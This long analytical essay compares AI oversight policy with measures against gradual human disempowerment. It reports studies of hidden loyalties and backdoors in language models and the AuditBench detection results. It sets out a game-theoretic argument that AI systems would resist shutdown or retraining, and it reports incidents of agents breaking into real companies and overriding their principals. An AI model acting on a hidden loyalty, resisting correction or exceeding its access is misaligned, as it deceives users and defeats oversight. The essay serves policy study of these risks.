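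Suppose a strike at a mine with 1,000 workers will succeed only if 700 join. Many want to strike but are afraid of being among the few who do. Their representatives could collect secret pledges that take effect only when 700 people have signed, so nobody would risk striking almost alone. The workers would need to trust that the count was honest and that the company couldn't see the names. Such pledges would help people with a common aim, but they would not settle a dispute between miners who want to keep the mine open and neighbours who want it closed.

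Coordination also works only if people have something to withhold. A critic of Greenblatt's proposal asked what a representative could do for a manual worker replaced by robots, and whether it would organise a march on the data centres. Greenblatt's case depends on timing, because the representatives are meant to help people use the power they have now. They could help the miners bargain before the mine automates, but they cannot replace measures that preserve ownership, tax revenue and votes.

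Another commenter feared that representatives loyal only to one person would cause enough conflict to lead to war. Some users are ruthless, and their representatives would be too. One suggestion was a government-run assembly in which every citizen has an equally powerful representative and the representatives debate under fixed rules. This would reduce inequality between representatives and give them a way to settle disputes. But it would put the government in charge of everyone's representative, which is dangerous if the government is what people need protection from.

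A more modest answer is to adapt the rules for human lawyers. A lawyer serves one client but may not lie to the court or help with a crime. Similar duties could limit what AI representatives do to other people, while still allowing the representatives to come from separate suppliers. Kulveit concludes that people would need a state committed to empowering its citizens. This seems right, because people would probably need a government to enforce pledges, pay for basic representatives and protect their independence. Loyal AI could help keep such a government accountable but would not be enough without one.

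### Why hidden loyalties matter to both agendas

None of this works if the representative secretly serves someone else. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) distinguishes hidden loyalties from two simpler faults, general political bias and backdoors (harmful behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger). A system with a sophisticated secret loyalty would work for someone's goals across many situations without needing a trigger. The paper focuses mainly on attacks by foreign states, insiders and terrorists, but a system could also favour its own developer or an official who controls it.

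Suppose 10 million people use a representative whose developer also sells insurance, and it steers each of them to a policy that costs $30 a year more than an equally good one. Each user has a minor agency problem that is hardly worth investigating, but the developer collects an extra $300 million a year. A small political bias could add up in the same way. If half of all voters use the representative and it persuades 2 percent of them to switch from one party to the other, it moves 1 percent of all votes and changes the gap between the parties by two percentage points, which could decide a close election.

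An auditor who discovered this would have found both a bad agent and a transfer of influence. Users could switch to another system, but that would not be enough if the developer had already used the money to lobby or the favoured party had taken office. A regulator or court would also have to find out who arranged the bias and who benefited. In government, a hidden loyalty could help an official seize power, which is why Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommended in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI projects audit their models for such loyalties.

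Tests for hidden loyalties do not cover open ones. If a law openly required every AI representative to put the government first, the tests would have nothing hidden to find, and people would need political means to oppose the law.

### How to test for a hidden loyalty

An auditor could test an AI representative for hidden loyalty to its developer by giving it 1,000 consumer complaints against the developer, then the same complaints with only the company's name changed to a rival's. If the representative advises users to drop 40 percent of the complaints against the developer but only 20 percent of those against the rival, the auditor has good reason to investigate. The test can catch a constant bias, but it can easily miss one that appears only in unusual circumstances. A system that recognises the test could also behave well until it is over.

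In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how well an AI investigator could find hidden behaviours in other models. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to confess it. Some subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, and others gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. With ten guesses per audit, the investigator identified the behaviour 35.5 percent of the time through ordinary conversation and 58 percent with the best tool, which used another model to generate many varied prompts. For the hardest group of models, its average success rate across all the tools was only 22 percent.

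The favouritism towards Anthropic researchers shows how much detection can depend on the method. The investigator rarely found it through conversation. A tool that made the model write the user's side of a conversation often produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, which gave the investigator a lead to check. With this tool, the investigator found the favouritism in 15 of 16 attempts on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

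A clean result from a test for hidden loyalties is only modestly reassuring. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a system has a hidden loyalty. If the test finds 58 percent of hidden loyalties and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the chance to about 4.5 percent. If it finds only 22 percent, the chance is still about 8 percent.

### What auditors need to see

The evidence is mixed on whether auditors need access to a model's internal workings. In the audit that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues organised, the only team that failed was the one without access to internals or training data. The successful teams had both, and the training data may have been more useful than the internals. In *AuditBench*, tools for reading internals did worse overall than the best methods of questioning. The tools did help with some models, though, and the investigator was a fairly small model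 that often had trouble using what they produced.

A test for loyalty to a particular person supports that explanation. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that questioning the model from outside failed until auditors knew whom it favoured, whereas checking the training data worked much better. This seriously limits public testing, because outsiders usually can't see the training data and may not know whom to suspect. Banerjee and Aarne recommend both examining the model's internals and auditing its training data.

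| Access | What auditors could check |
|---|---|
| Training data and its history | Whether someone added material that favours a person or company |
| The model's internals | Signs of a loyalty that does not appear in its answers |
| Standing instructions | Whether the operator told the system to favour someone, without any retraining |
| The version in use | Whether it is the same model that the auditors examined |

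Auditors also need to know which AI systems produced a model's training data. Banerjee and Aarne warn that a compromised model could pass a secret loyalty to its successors through the training data it writes. An audit of one model may therefore have to include the earlier models that helped train it.

The person or company under suspicion should not decide what the auditors see. If a government system might favour the president, for example, technical staff who work for the legislature or a court should examine it.

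Greenblatt's proposal for mandatory fine-tuning access would let outside firms study and retrain a developer's model, but they would not necessarily see the data used to train it. A union could then build an AI representative for its members on a model that already favoured the developer, and the union's own training might not remove the bias. A law that requires fine-tuning access should therefore also let independent auditors inspect the developer's training records.

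## Where one agenda undermines the other

Giving auditors access to developers' training records would help both agendas. Other measures help one but undermine the other, and the two agendas conflict most over whether AI systems should be able to own anything.

### Property and contracts for AI systems

Kulveit and colleagues list limits on AI ownership as one way to keep AI systems from gaining too much influence. In the earlier model of investment returns, AI systems that kept one percentage point of people's return held 37 percent of all wealth after 50 years. A ban on AI ownership would prevent them from building up that share.

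Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, propose nearly the opposite. They would let AI systems make contracts, hold property and sue people who harm them, arguing that a system with something to lose has less reason to turn against people.

The argument concerns AI systems that have goals at odds with people's, can anticipate what people will do, and are moderately powerful, meaning that people can't reliably control them but they can't easily defeat humanity. Under current law, such a system belongs to its developer. If it shares 40 percent of the developer's goals, the developer gains by replacing it with one that shares 80 percent. The old system can't pursue its goals once the developer shuts it down or retrains it, so it has a reason to resist. Police and governments would take the developer's side, which gives the system a reason to act against people in general.

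Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game between people and an AI. People "attack" by shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own goals. The payoff numbers are invented, and only their order matters.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
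| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other side holds back, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000, and if the other side attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of nothing. Both sides therefore attack and end up with 1,000 each, although they could have had 3,000 each. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

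Threats of punishment don't change the outcome, because a system that already expects people to shut it down has nothing more to lose. A legal right not to be shut down might help, but only if there is enough to divide. Suppose people can still make the AI work for them but must leave it part of the 5,000. The AI will obey only if it gets more than the 1,000 it could win by fighting, and people will prefer this arrangement to leaving the AI alone only if they keep more than 3,000. Any concession between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both. If the total is only 3,999, no concession does. People also lose whatever the AI gains, so the AI has good reason to doubt that they will keep their word.

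Trade is different because both sides gain from it. For example, people could give an AI system computing power to use as it likes in return for a new vaccine. Courts can enforce small bargains like this, but a contract not to attack would be worthless because no court would be left to enforce it against the winner. In the model, each exchange is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have won by a surprise attack.

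This total leaves out impatience. If the two sides are too impatient, no number of exchanges makes trade worth more than an attack, although Salib and Goldstein say that including impatience would generally just increase the number needed. If each exchange is worth 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000, which is always less than an attack. Trade is worth more only if the loss is below 0.06 percent per exchange. That condition is easy to meet with thousands of small trades a day, but almost impossible with a few large deals a year.

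The model also assumes that the benefit of attacking is the same at any time. In practice, an AI system that had traded for years would have more resources and a better chance of winning. Even with trade, a side that expects to be attacked does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want people to grant the rights early, to signal that they intend to cooperate.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Salib and Goldstein cite research that found less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but they come from groups of people with similar abilities who could keep trading indefinitely.

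AI systems might stop needing anything from people. Salib and Goldstein respond with the economic idea of comparative advantage. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but she would give up $500 in fees, so she saves money by paying a slower accountant $300. Similarly, an AI system short of computer chips might pay people to maintain its servers and save its chips for work it values more. But if it were short of energy, the people it hired would use up energy it needed, and it would have a reason to let them starve. The proposal therefore works only as long as people have something useful to sell, and the dependence route puts that in doubt.

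### A peaceful loss of influence

People could still lose most of their relative influence even if the bargain worked perfectly. Suppose people begin with wealth of 100 and AI systems with nothing, and each side receives half of all gains from trade. Once those gains reach 1,800, people have 1,000 and AI systems have 900. People are ten times richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen from 100 percent to 53. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* uses the term "peaceful human disempowerment" for a decline in which people lose relative wealth and power without violence or catastrophe.

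Salib and Goldstein think it is safer to grant the rights too early than too late, because people could still control weak systems that had them. They recognise that the rights might be hard to withdraw, but expect people to unite and override them if AI systems did something terrifying. That is plausible after a failed attack, but much less so if AI systems merely get richer every year, since no single event would persuade people to act. In Davidson's scenario where everyone loses influence, people even become keener on AI rights.

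In the podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (AXRP, 2026), Assadi argues that AI systems should have broad rights to earn wages, refuse work and own anything a person can own, including shares and land. Assadi notes that Salib and Goldstein expect AI systems to go on employing people, for example in data centres. If AI systems stopped employing people, they would need another reason to leave people's property alone. They might fear that taking it would make their own property less secure, but this fear protects weak owners only if strong owners think their property could also be taken. The British in New Zealand confiscated Māori land without losing their own.

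Some American states are moving to deny AI systems legal personhood. Idaho, North Dakota and Utah have already passed such laws, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), and the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would do the same. The Ohio bill would also stop AI systems from owning property or making decisions for a company, News From The States reports. Its sponsor wants courts to hold a human responsible when an AI system causes harm. Banning AI systems from owning property can therefore also serve the agency-failure agenda, because a developer couldn't leave its liabilities with an AI system that has no money.

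A tax on what AI systems earn would be a compromise. Salib and Goldstein's own numbers can show what it would cost, if people receive the revenue:

| Tax on the AI's gain | AI's gain per exchange | People's gain per exchange | People's share of the gains | Exchanges before the AI gains more than by attacking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 50% | 1,667 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4.5 | 75% | 3,334 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 5.7 | 95% | 16,667 |

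A higher tax protects people's share but gives the AI less reason to keep the peace. The AI would also have to trust future governments not to raise the rate.

Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. They would forbid AI systems to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. Systems might also have to report what they use computing power for. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much it helped the system escape control, since it might cause no immediate damage. Salib and Goldstein would not give AI systems a right to copy themselves or a broad right to privacy.

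A narrower version might let an AI system spend its earnings only on computing power, up to a limit, and forbid it to own shares or land. The system would still have something to lose, but it couldn't build a fortune from investments. Such a scheme is worth considering only if developers fail to produce systems they can control. If oversight and training keep AI systems from having goals that conflict with people's, people don't need to pay them to cooperate.

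### Cheaper oversight and the end of a job

Better auditing can make AI safer to use and so encourage employers to replace people with it. Suppose a clerk costs a company 100 a year. An AI system that does the same work costs 10 to run, but the company also has to pay 40 to oversee it and expects its remaining errors to cost 60.

| | Clerk | AI system today | AI system with better auditing |
|---|---|---|---|
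| Pay or running cost | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Oversight | – | 40 | 10 |
| Expected errors | – | 60 | 20 |
| Total | 100 | 110 | 40 |

The company keeps the clerk at first because the AI system costs 10 more than the clerk. Better auditing then lowers the cost of oversight to 10 and the cost of errors to 20, so the company saves 60 by replacing the clerk. The company would probably have replaced the clerk long before auditing became that good, because any improvement worth more than 10 makes the AI system cheaper.

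People may lose influence even before then. Kulveit and colleagues point out that firms and individuals have less reason to invest in human skills once they expect AI to take over a task. If young people stop training as clerks because auditing is improving, experienced clerks become scarce and expensive, which gives employers another reason to automate.

Better models could eventually have the same effect without any help from auditors. If a new model made fewer mistakes and the cost of errors fell from 60 to 45, the total would be 95 and the clerk would still lose the job. Auditing would then only make the loss come sooner, but that matters to a clerk who could have used two more years to bargain for a share of the company.

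The clerk's job also depends on who pays for mistakes. If the errors harm customers who can't recover their losses, the company has little reason to pay for oversight. The AI system then costs the company only 10, and it replaces the clerk at once. Holding the company liable keeps the clerk employed longer and creates demand for better oversight, so supporters of both agendas have reason to favor liability. But the clerk then keeps the job only until someone builds a better auditing tool.

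In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson thinks people can gain by handing decisions to more competent AI. If so, keeping people in decision-making jobs may not be a good aim. Davidson argues that it would very likely be bad to stop AI from replacing people once there was strong evidence that the AI was deeply aligned, and expects people's wealth, their formal authority, and truthful advice from AI to keep decisions in their interests.

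This is persuasive where the people affected have wealth and authority. A patient with good insurance, for example, has little reason to prefer a less accurate human doctor. The clerk has neither wealth nor authority over the company. The audit also wouldn't provide the evidence Davidson has in mind, because it shows only that the system makes few mistakes that are expensive for the company, not whether it serves the clerk.

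Making auditing worse to save jobs would be a mistake, because people also suffer from the errors that better auditing would have caught. Saving this particular job would take a tax of at least 60 on the AI system, but the government could use the revenue from a much smaller tax to give people a stake in the gains.

Governments and charities that fund oversight research could start with tasks that no person could do, such as searching 481 million transcripts for break-ins. Using AI for these tasks would not replace any workers. This would reduce the conflict only for a while, because a method that finds faults in a laboratory's models will often work in an insurance office too, where it could replace staff.

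A country that protects jobs on its own may also fall behind economically. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up AI's economic benefits to preserve people's influence, the most powerful economies may be the ones where people have the least influence.

### Obedience and the power to refuse

Anyone who uses an AI system wants it to follow instructions, and much oversight work aims to make it do so reliably. But a government whose AI systems obey every order no longer has to worry that subordinates will refuse unlawful ones.

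An audit that measures obedience could select against systems that refuse unlawful orders. Suppose two systems each receive 1,000 orders, ten of which are plainly unlawful. The first obeys them all and scores 100 percent. The second refuses nine of the unlawful orders but also wrongly refuses ten of the lawful ones, or about 1 percent, so it scores 98.1 percent. The audit would rank the first system higher, even though that system would obey an order to help falsify an election.

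The second system would also be hard to defend in public. Ten of its 19 refusals were mistakes, and each may have delayed somebody's pension or building permit. If only one order in 1,000 were unlawful, more than 90 percent of its refusals would be mistakes. Officials could then make an honest case, backed by good figures, for removing its ability to refuse.

The case for strict obedience is that a system able to refuse can do so for bad reasons. The Claude models that broke into real organisations' systems had concluded that those systems were simulated, and a model with equally poor judgement might mistake an ordinary change of government for a coup. A model with aims of its own could use the law as an excuse to refuse. It could also refuse to let people correct it, which is one of the main dangers oversight is meant to prevent. Human refusal is less risky because an official who refuses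 wrongly affects one office and a colleague can take over. Assadi's proposed right to refuse work wouldn't solve the problem, since a system could use it to avoid a lawful task it disliked.

A reasonable compromise is to let a system refuse certain orders but never resist people. It could stop work, explain why and send a record to a court, but it would not be allowed to deceive anyone, sabotage the order or prevent people from shutting it down and retraining it. Developers could then train the system to obey almost every order, including every order to stop, while letting it refuse orders that involve force, detention or elections. Law-following AI could work this way.

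A minister could still replace a system that refused, so the compromise works best where replacing it requires another branch's consent. Even without that requirement, the refusal would cause a delay and leave a record.

Auditors could help by including unlawful orders in their tests and counting obedience to them as a failure. They could score wrongful refusals and wrongful compliance separately. The ministry should not decide alone which orders to test, because it could exclude the cases that matter.

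### One laboratory or many

Overseeing a few AI developers is much easier than overseeing many. With 60 qualified evaluators, three laboratories could have 20 each, but 30 laboratories could have only two each. Developers are also more likely to cut corners if they fear losing a race to rivals. But having fewer developers gives each one more power.

Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, has considered the extreme case of a single nationalised laboratory. Douglas guesses that it would probably help to avoid a race, making misaligned AI less likely, and would reduce the chance that someone misuses the technology. But it might make a coup more likely, and even without one, citizens would be more likely to lose power to the state. Society would also prepare less. When many companies release advanced systems, banks and hospitals encounter new attacks early and learn to defend themselves,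 which they can't do while the technology stays inside one government laboratory.

The two agendas conflict over how many developers of advanced AI there should be. People who mainly fear accidents will want fewer than people who mainly fear a dictator. Suppose each developer independently has a 2 percent chance per year of releasing a seriously dangerous system. The chance of at least one such release in a year is 2 percent with one developer and about 33 percent with 20. But suppose a group of officials secretly gains control of one developer. They control all advanced AI if it is the only developer, and a twentieth if it is one of 20 equal rivals.

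Both figures make their side of the argument look stronger than it is. A national laboratory ends the race within one country but may speed up the race with others. Twenty companies don't necessarily spread power very widely, since the same few investors may own most of them. Having many developers, as in Davidson's scenario with about 20 leading companies, can also make it harder for anyone to keep control, because a smaller group could more easily agree to hold back.

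Nationalisation could also weaken the oversight it is supposed to make easier. METR can publish findings about Anthropic without the company's approval, partly because neither controls the other. A government that owned the only laboratory would be inspecting itself, and it could classify any embarrassing result. The claim that one laboratory is easier to oversee is therefore convincing only if the overseers are independent of the government that owns it.

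One compromise would be to concentrate the most dangerous work and divide control over it. A country could license a few sites to train the largest models, with permanent inspectors whom the legislature appoints and pays. Copying or retraining a finished model would require consent from two independent bodies. Outside firms would have a legal right to adapt the models for their own customers, as in Greenblatt's proposal for fine-tuning access. There would be few enough sites to inspect, and many organisations would still have some use of the models.

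The licences would be valuable, so their holders would lobby to keep new competitors out and might present this as a safety measure. This would be harder if the licences expired every few years and the legislature had to justify each renewal. But a government could also use the power to cancel licences to punish a company whose models gave voters advice that officials disliked.

### Reviewers who approve what the machine says

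A measure meant to preserve people's influence can also make oversight worse. A law might require a person to approve every decision an AI system makes about loans, benefits or medical scans. This saves a job and appears to add a check. But people tend to accept a machine's suggestions even when they could have spotted the error, a habit psychologists call automation bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

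| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

This is strong evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead even experts. But the study was small, and it compared good suggestions with bad ones, so it doesn't show how the same radiologists would have done alone. Wrong suggestions were also more common than they would probably be in ordinary use, and a reviewer who almost never sees a mistake may become even less alert.

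If a system graded 1,000 scans and got 50 wrong, a very experienced radiologist acting as a mandatory reviewer would correct about 23 of the errors at the rates in the study, and an inexperienced one would correct about ten. The experienced radiologist would also change about 168 of the 950 correct grades to incorrect ones. That figure probably exaggerates the harm, because grading scans is partly a matter of judgement, but a human check can still make a fairly accurate system worse.

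The damage is greater if the reviewer's signature replaces other checks. A hospital might stop testing samples of the system's work because a doctor has approved every result, and it can then blame the doctor when something goes wrong. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of automation bias, but knowing that they might rely too much on a machine isn't enough to stop people from doing so.

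The best argument for keeping reviewers is that they do more than find errors. An official who misses most wrong calculations may still notice an order to stop paying benefits in opposition districts. Reviewers also keep some of the knowledge that people would need to take the work back. But neither benefit requires a person to sign thousands of routine decisions a day.

Employers can make reviewers' checks more genuine by having them record their own judgement before seeing the machine's. They can also plant known errors among the cases and measure how many each reviewer catches. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring AI systems to produce work that people can understand, which would give reviewers more than a recommendation to examine.

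Independent judgement costs more, though, because a clerk who works through each case before seeing the AI system's answer costs almost as much as a clerk working without the system, and the company must also pay for the system. A company that has to employ a reviewer but can decide how the reviewer works will usually pick the cheapest method, which is to show the machine's answer first and allow a few seconds to approve it. To preserve both the reviewer's job and a real check on the system, a law would have to set a minimum standard for catching planted errors and make the company pay when its reviewers fall below it.

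## Which work should come first

A legislature that spends this year on standards for human reviewers may have no time left for laws on ownership, and a researcher who builds auditing tools has less time to study how institutions stop needing people. Which work should come first depends largely on how much time there is to respond to each problem and who is able to respond.

### The case for waiting

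In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson argues for putting off work on influence erosion. By the time a coup or an AI takeover becomes apparent, it may be too late to stop, and whoever is behind it will resist attempts to do so. Influence erosion, by contrast, would happen gradually and in plain view, so people would understand it much better once it had begun, and they could use powerful AI to respond. If everyone stood to lose power, everyone would have an extremely strong reason to act. Davidson accepts that the problem will deserve attention while it is happening.

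This works only if people can finish responding before they lose the means to respond. Suppose the mining company needs four years to automate, the miners see clear signs after two, and a law giving them shares takes three years to pass. If they wait for the signs, the law will pass a year after their last chance to strike for it. If they start at once, they have a year to spare. Even though the decline is slow, the wages and the clinic may look safe until the miners have no leverage left.

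The signs may also be hard to read. Kulveit and colleagues expect that rapid growth could mask the loss of human influence, because the economy would be thriving by the usual measures. In the scenario Davidson constructed to test the idea, people prefer AI systems that play down the danger, and companies stop offering systems that are truthful on certain subjects. Davidson doubts that companies would go this far, since AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and employees would want honest systems for themselves. But the first reason doesn't apply to humanity's share of influence, which people can't check. Davidson agreed in the comments that AI advisers are more likely to give too little warning of a relative loss of influence than of everyone dying.

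Good advice also helps only if someone takes it, and one reply to Davidson pointed out that political leaders today regularly appoint or listen to bad advisers. Help from AI is useful only if the AI is honest, so Davidson's reason for deferring work on influence erosion is also a reason to work on oversight now.

The argument about incentives fits badly with the rest of Davidson's view. People have the strongest reason to respond if everyone is losing power, but Davidson thinks it much more likely that a few people keep power. Those few would have the least reason to respond, even though they would be best placed to do so.

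Even leaders who expected to lose power eventually might not act. A co-author of the paper on gradual disempowerment described a bargain some might accept, in which they stay rich and powerful for a hundred years before their AI systems take over. As more people took such deals, others would have to compete for power in the short term, even if they cared about the distant future. Leaders who preferred to cooperate would still have to agree on how to divide the gains. Davidson found it hard to see why people could never take back control from systems that don't seek power. That doubt is reasonable for AI systems, but it doesn't address employers and governments that don't want to give control back.

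### Hanson's advice after 2026

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, Hanson gave similar advice to wait on agency problems, because people still knew so little about the details of powerful AI. That reason no longer applies, since some of those details emerged within a few years. A later comment on the post described a 2023 experiment by Phelps and Ranson, in which agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. By the end of 2026, AI agents had broken into real companies' systems, and OpenAI had shelved a model partly for deceptive behaviour.

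The case for waiting until more is known was stronger in 2019, because auditors now learn mostly by running capable models through realistic situations, which nobody could have done then. Waiting also assumes that people will act once they know enough, yet Anthropic had described the tendencies behind its models' break-ins before the break-ins came to light.

Davidson expects people to respond to trouble they can see, and OpenAI's recent record supports this. According to its *Research acceleration*, the company's documented work on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, as it hired new people and existing researchers moved over. Growth picked up significantly after the Hugging Face break-in in July. However, the break-in was a single event with a clear victim. Nobody will be able to name the day on which office workers lost the power to bargain, so that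 loss may not prompt a similar response.

### Payoff and difficulty

In *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt ranks measures against the erosion of human influence by payoff relative to difficulty. The top two are letting outside firms fine-tune models and developing AI representatives. The third is raising public awareness, which companies could do by being more open, releasing models steadily and demonstrating what they can do. Greenblatt thinks redistributing wealth and preserving democracy are good aims, but that extra work on them now would probably achieve less. AI-assisted contracts and faster government procedures would also be good but seem hard to advance yet. The ranking covers only this threat. Greenblatt considers misaligned AI more likely to disempower everyone and works on that instead.

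This example uses invented numbers to show how the criterion works and how much it depends on timing. A constitutional amendment to protect people's investment accounts is worth 100 if it passes, has a 25 percent chance of passing, and needs ten people to campaign for five years. An industry norm on fine-tuning access is worth 20 if adopted, has a 50 percent chance of adoption, and needs five people for one year. The amendment has an expected value of 2.5 per person and the norm has 2, so the amendment comes first. But if employers will need most workers for only three more years, a five-year campaign would finish too late, and the norm would come first because the amendment's expected value may fall to almost nothing.

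Ranking each measure separately can also undervalue those that make others easier. Laine, who wrote *The Intelligence Curse* with Drago, replied to Greenblatt that governments are unlikely to adopt a new way of coordinating unless someone has already tried it at scale. A city that lets residents use AI to negotiate its budget might gain little directly, but a national parliament could later copy the method if it worked.

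Kulveit and colleagues regard limits on AI influence as mostly stopgaps, but think they could be important steps towards something sturdier. They also say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. How much a stopgap helps therefore depends on what people do with the time it gives them. A two-year ban on companies run entirely by AI would achieve little on its own, but much more if the legislature used the two years to set up accounts in people's own names.

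People's leverage can also limit the harm from agency failure. A commenter on Davidson's notes argued that even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic if people remained economically indispensable. Another added that terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens, but only because they needed them. There are dreadful exceptions, and this protection ends once AI can do people's work. Still, ranking measures only by how well they counter influence erosion would miss this benefit.

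It makes sense to divide the work by whether it can wait. Greenblatt would have AI representatives study how whole civilisations stay aligned with people, since the subject is hard and they could research it later. Kulveit and colleagues want people to begin that research now. Some of it can probably wait if trustworthy AI arrives in time, but winning legal rights can't, because people need leverage to get them.

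### How fast AI is improving

The best new evidence on speed concerns pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models. The figures measure each model's error in predicting text from OpenAI's own code. This error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

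The difference matters to anyone planning a law. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* reports that a model with a score of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and predicts more transformative abilities at scores between 0.68 and 0.70. Moving from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and nearly three years at the old one. A legislature could pass a difficult bill in three years but probably not in five months.

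There are good reasons not to extend the new rate far into the future. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied the accumulated research all at once. OpenAI also gives most of the credit to long-term investments in research and computing power, and a smaller part to automation. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* reports that Toby Ord fears the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which it considers doubtful but possible.

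The score also leaves out much of what makes models useful. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the score does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. OpenAI's score barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Progress before 2026 was therefore faster than the score suggests, and the sevenfold figure overstates the change.

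Broader measures show a smaller acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times for METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI is improving about twice as fast as before. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that about 80 percent of the acceleration could come from using AI in research. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) had already found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason before answering.

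Progress on real work may still be slower than forecasters expect. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that records from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks than popular forecasts implied. OpenAI estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 percent in March to 46 percent in October. That is a fast improvement, but people still have to step in on more than half of these tasks.

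Planning for a doubling therefore seems safer than planning for a sevenfold increase. Employers also take time to reorganise around a new model, so people may lose leverage more slowly than AI improves.

If progress is fast, oversight comes first, along with measures that need only a company's consent or an existing law. OpenAI expects work on alignment and monitoring to lag behind the fastest possible progress in pretraining, and expects today's main auditing methods to become less effective. Greenblatt thinks public awareness is less valuable when progress is fast, because it has less time to change anything. If people have ten years or more, constitutional protections and trials of new democratic procedures become higher priorities. Delaying a measure also becomes safer, but only if the measure would take much less than ten years.

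Laine argued against giving up on slower measures. Faster AI may also help people gain power quickly, so they could achieve a great deal in the last year their work is valuable. A small business might grow tenfold in that year. But a union still has to win its members' trust, and elections come on fixed dates.

Slowing AI development would give both agendas more time. OpenAI proposes that developers agree not to go below certain error scores until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan also wants shared measures for pacing development, though he warns that a limit based on this score alone has drawbacks. Under OpenAI's proposal, the pause would end once developers could understand and monitor their models well enough, whether or not people had secured any lasting rights. Legislators who want time for new laws would have to ask for a separate condition.

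### Who can do the work

The two agendas mostly need different people. An engineer who studies hidden loyalties at Anthropic could not easily swap jobs with a union lawyer or with someone who negotiates a pension fund's stake in a mine. When OpenAI moves researchers into alignment, it takes them from other research, not from courts or unions.

Fixing AI agents and preserving human influence compete for research money. Economists and political scientists could study either how to hold AI developers liable or how governments behave when they no longer need workers, and both subjects depend on a small number of funders. AI companies have a commercial reason to pay for better oversight, because customers want reliable systems, but much less reason to pay for research on how workers could bargain with them. Charities and governments therefore have a reason to give influence erosion a larger share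 of their money than its share of the total risk.

Political attention is harder to divide, and it tends to follow dramatic events. After a break-in, legislators will probably want to discuss security before the tax base. People who want to preserve human influence could add their measures to the security bill instead of seeking a separate one. For example, a law that lets independent auditors inspect AI systems in large companies could also require those companies to report which decisions the systems make and how often managers change them.

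### Signs that effort should move

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence directly. They suggest recording AI's share of GDP separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting the major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Their other proposed measures include how much AI systems spend without supervision and how large a part they play in lobbying.

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | How it could mislead |
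|---|---|---|
| AI's share of GDP | More production happens without people | It can fall when AI gets cheaper |
| Major corporate decisions made mainly by AI | Managers have less say | A signature can make a decision look human |
| Unsupervised spending by AI | AI systems direct more resources | Quick approvals can pass for supervision |
| Share of popular content that AI creates | People have less influence on culture | People may have directed the work closely |
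| Complexity of new laws | Citizens find the law harder to follow | Human lawyers also write complicated laws |

AI's share of GDP can understate how much the economy depends on AI. If an insurer replaces $20 million of wages with AI services that cost $2 million, AI's measured contribution is $2 million, even though it handles every claim. If the price then halves, so does the measured contribution, but the insurer depends on AI just as much. A better measure would also account for what it would cost to have people do the same work.

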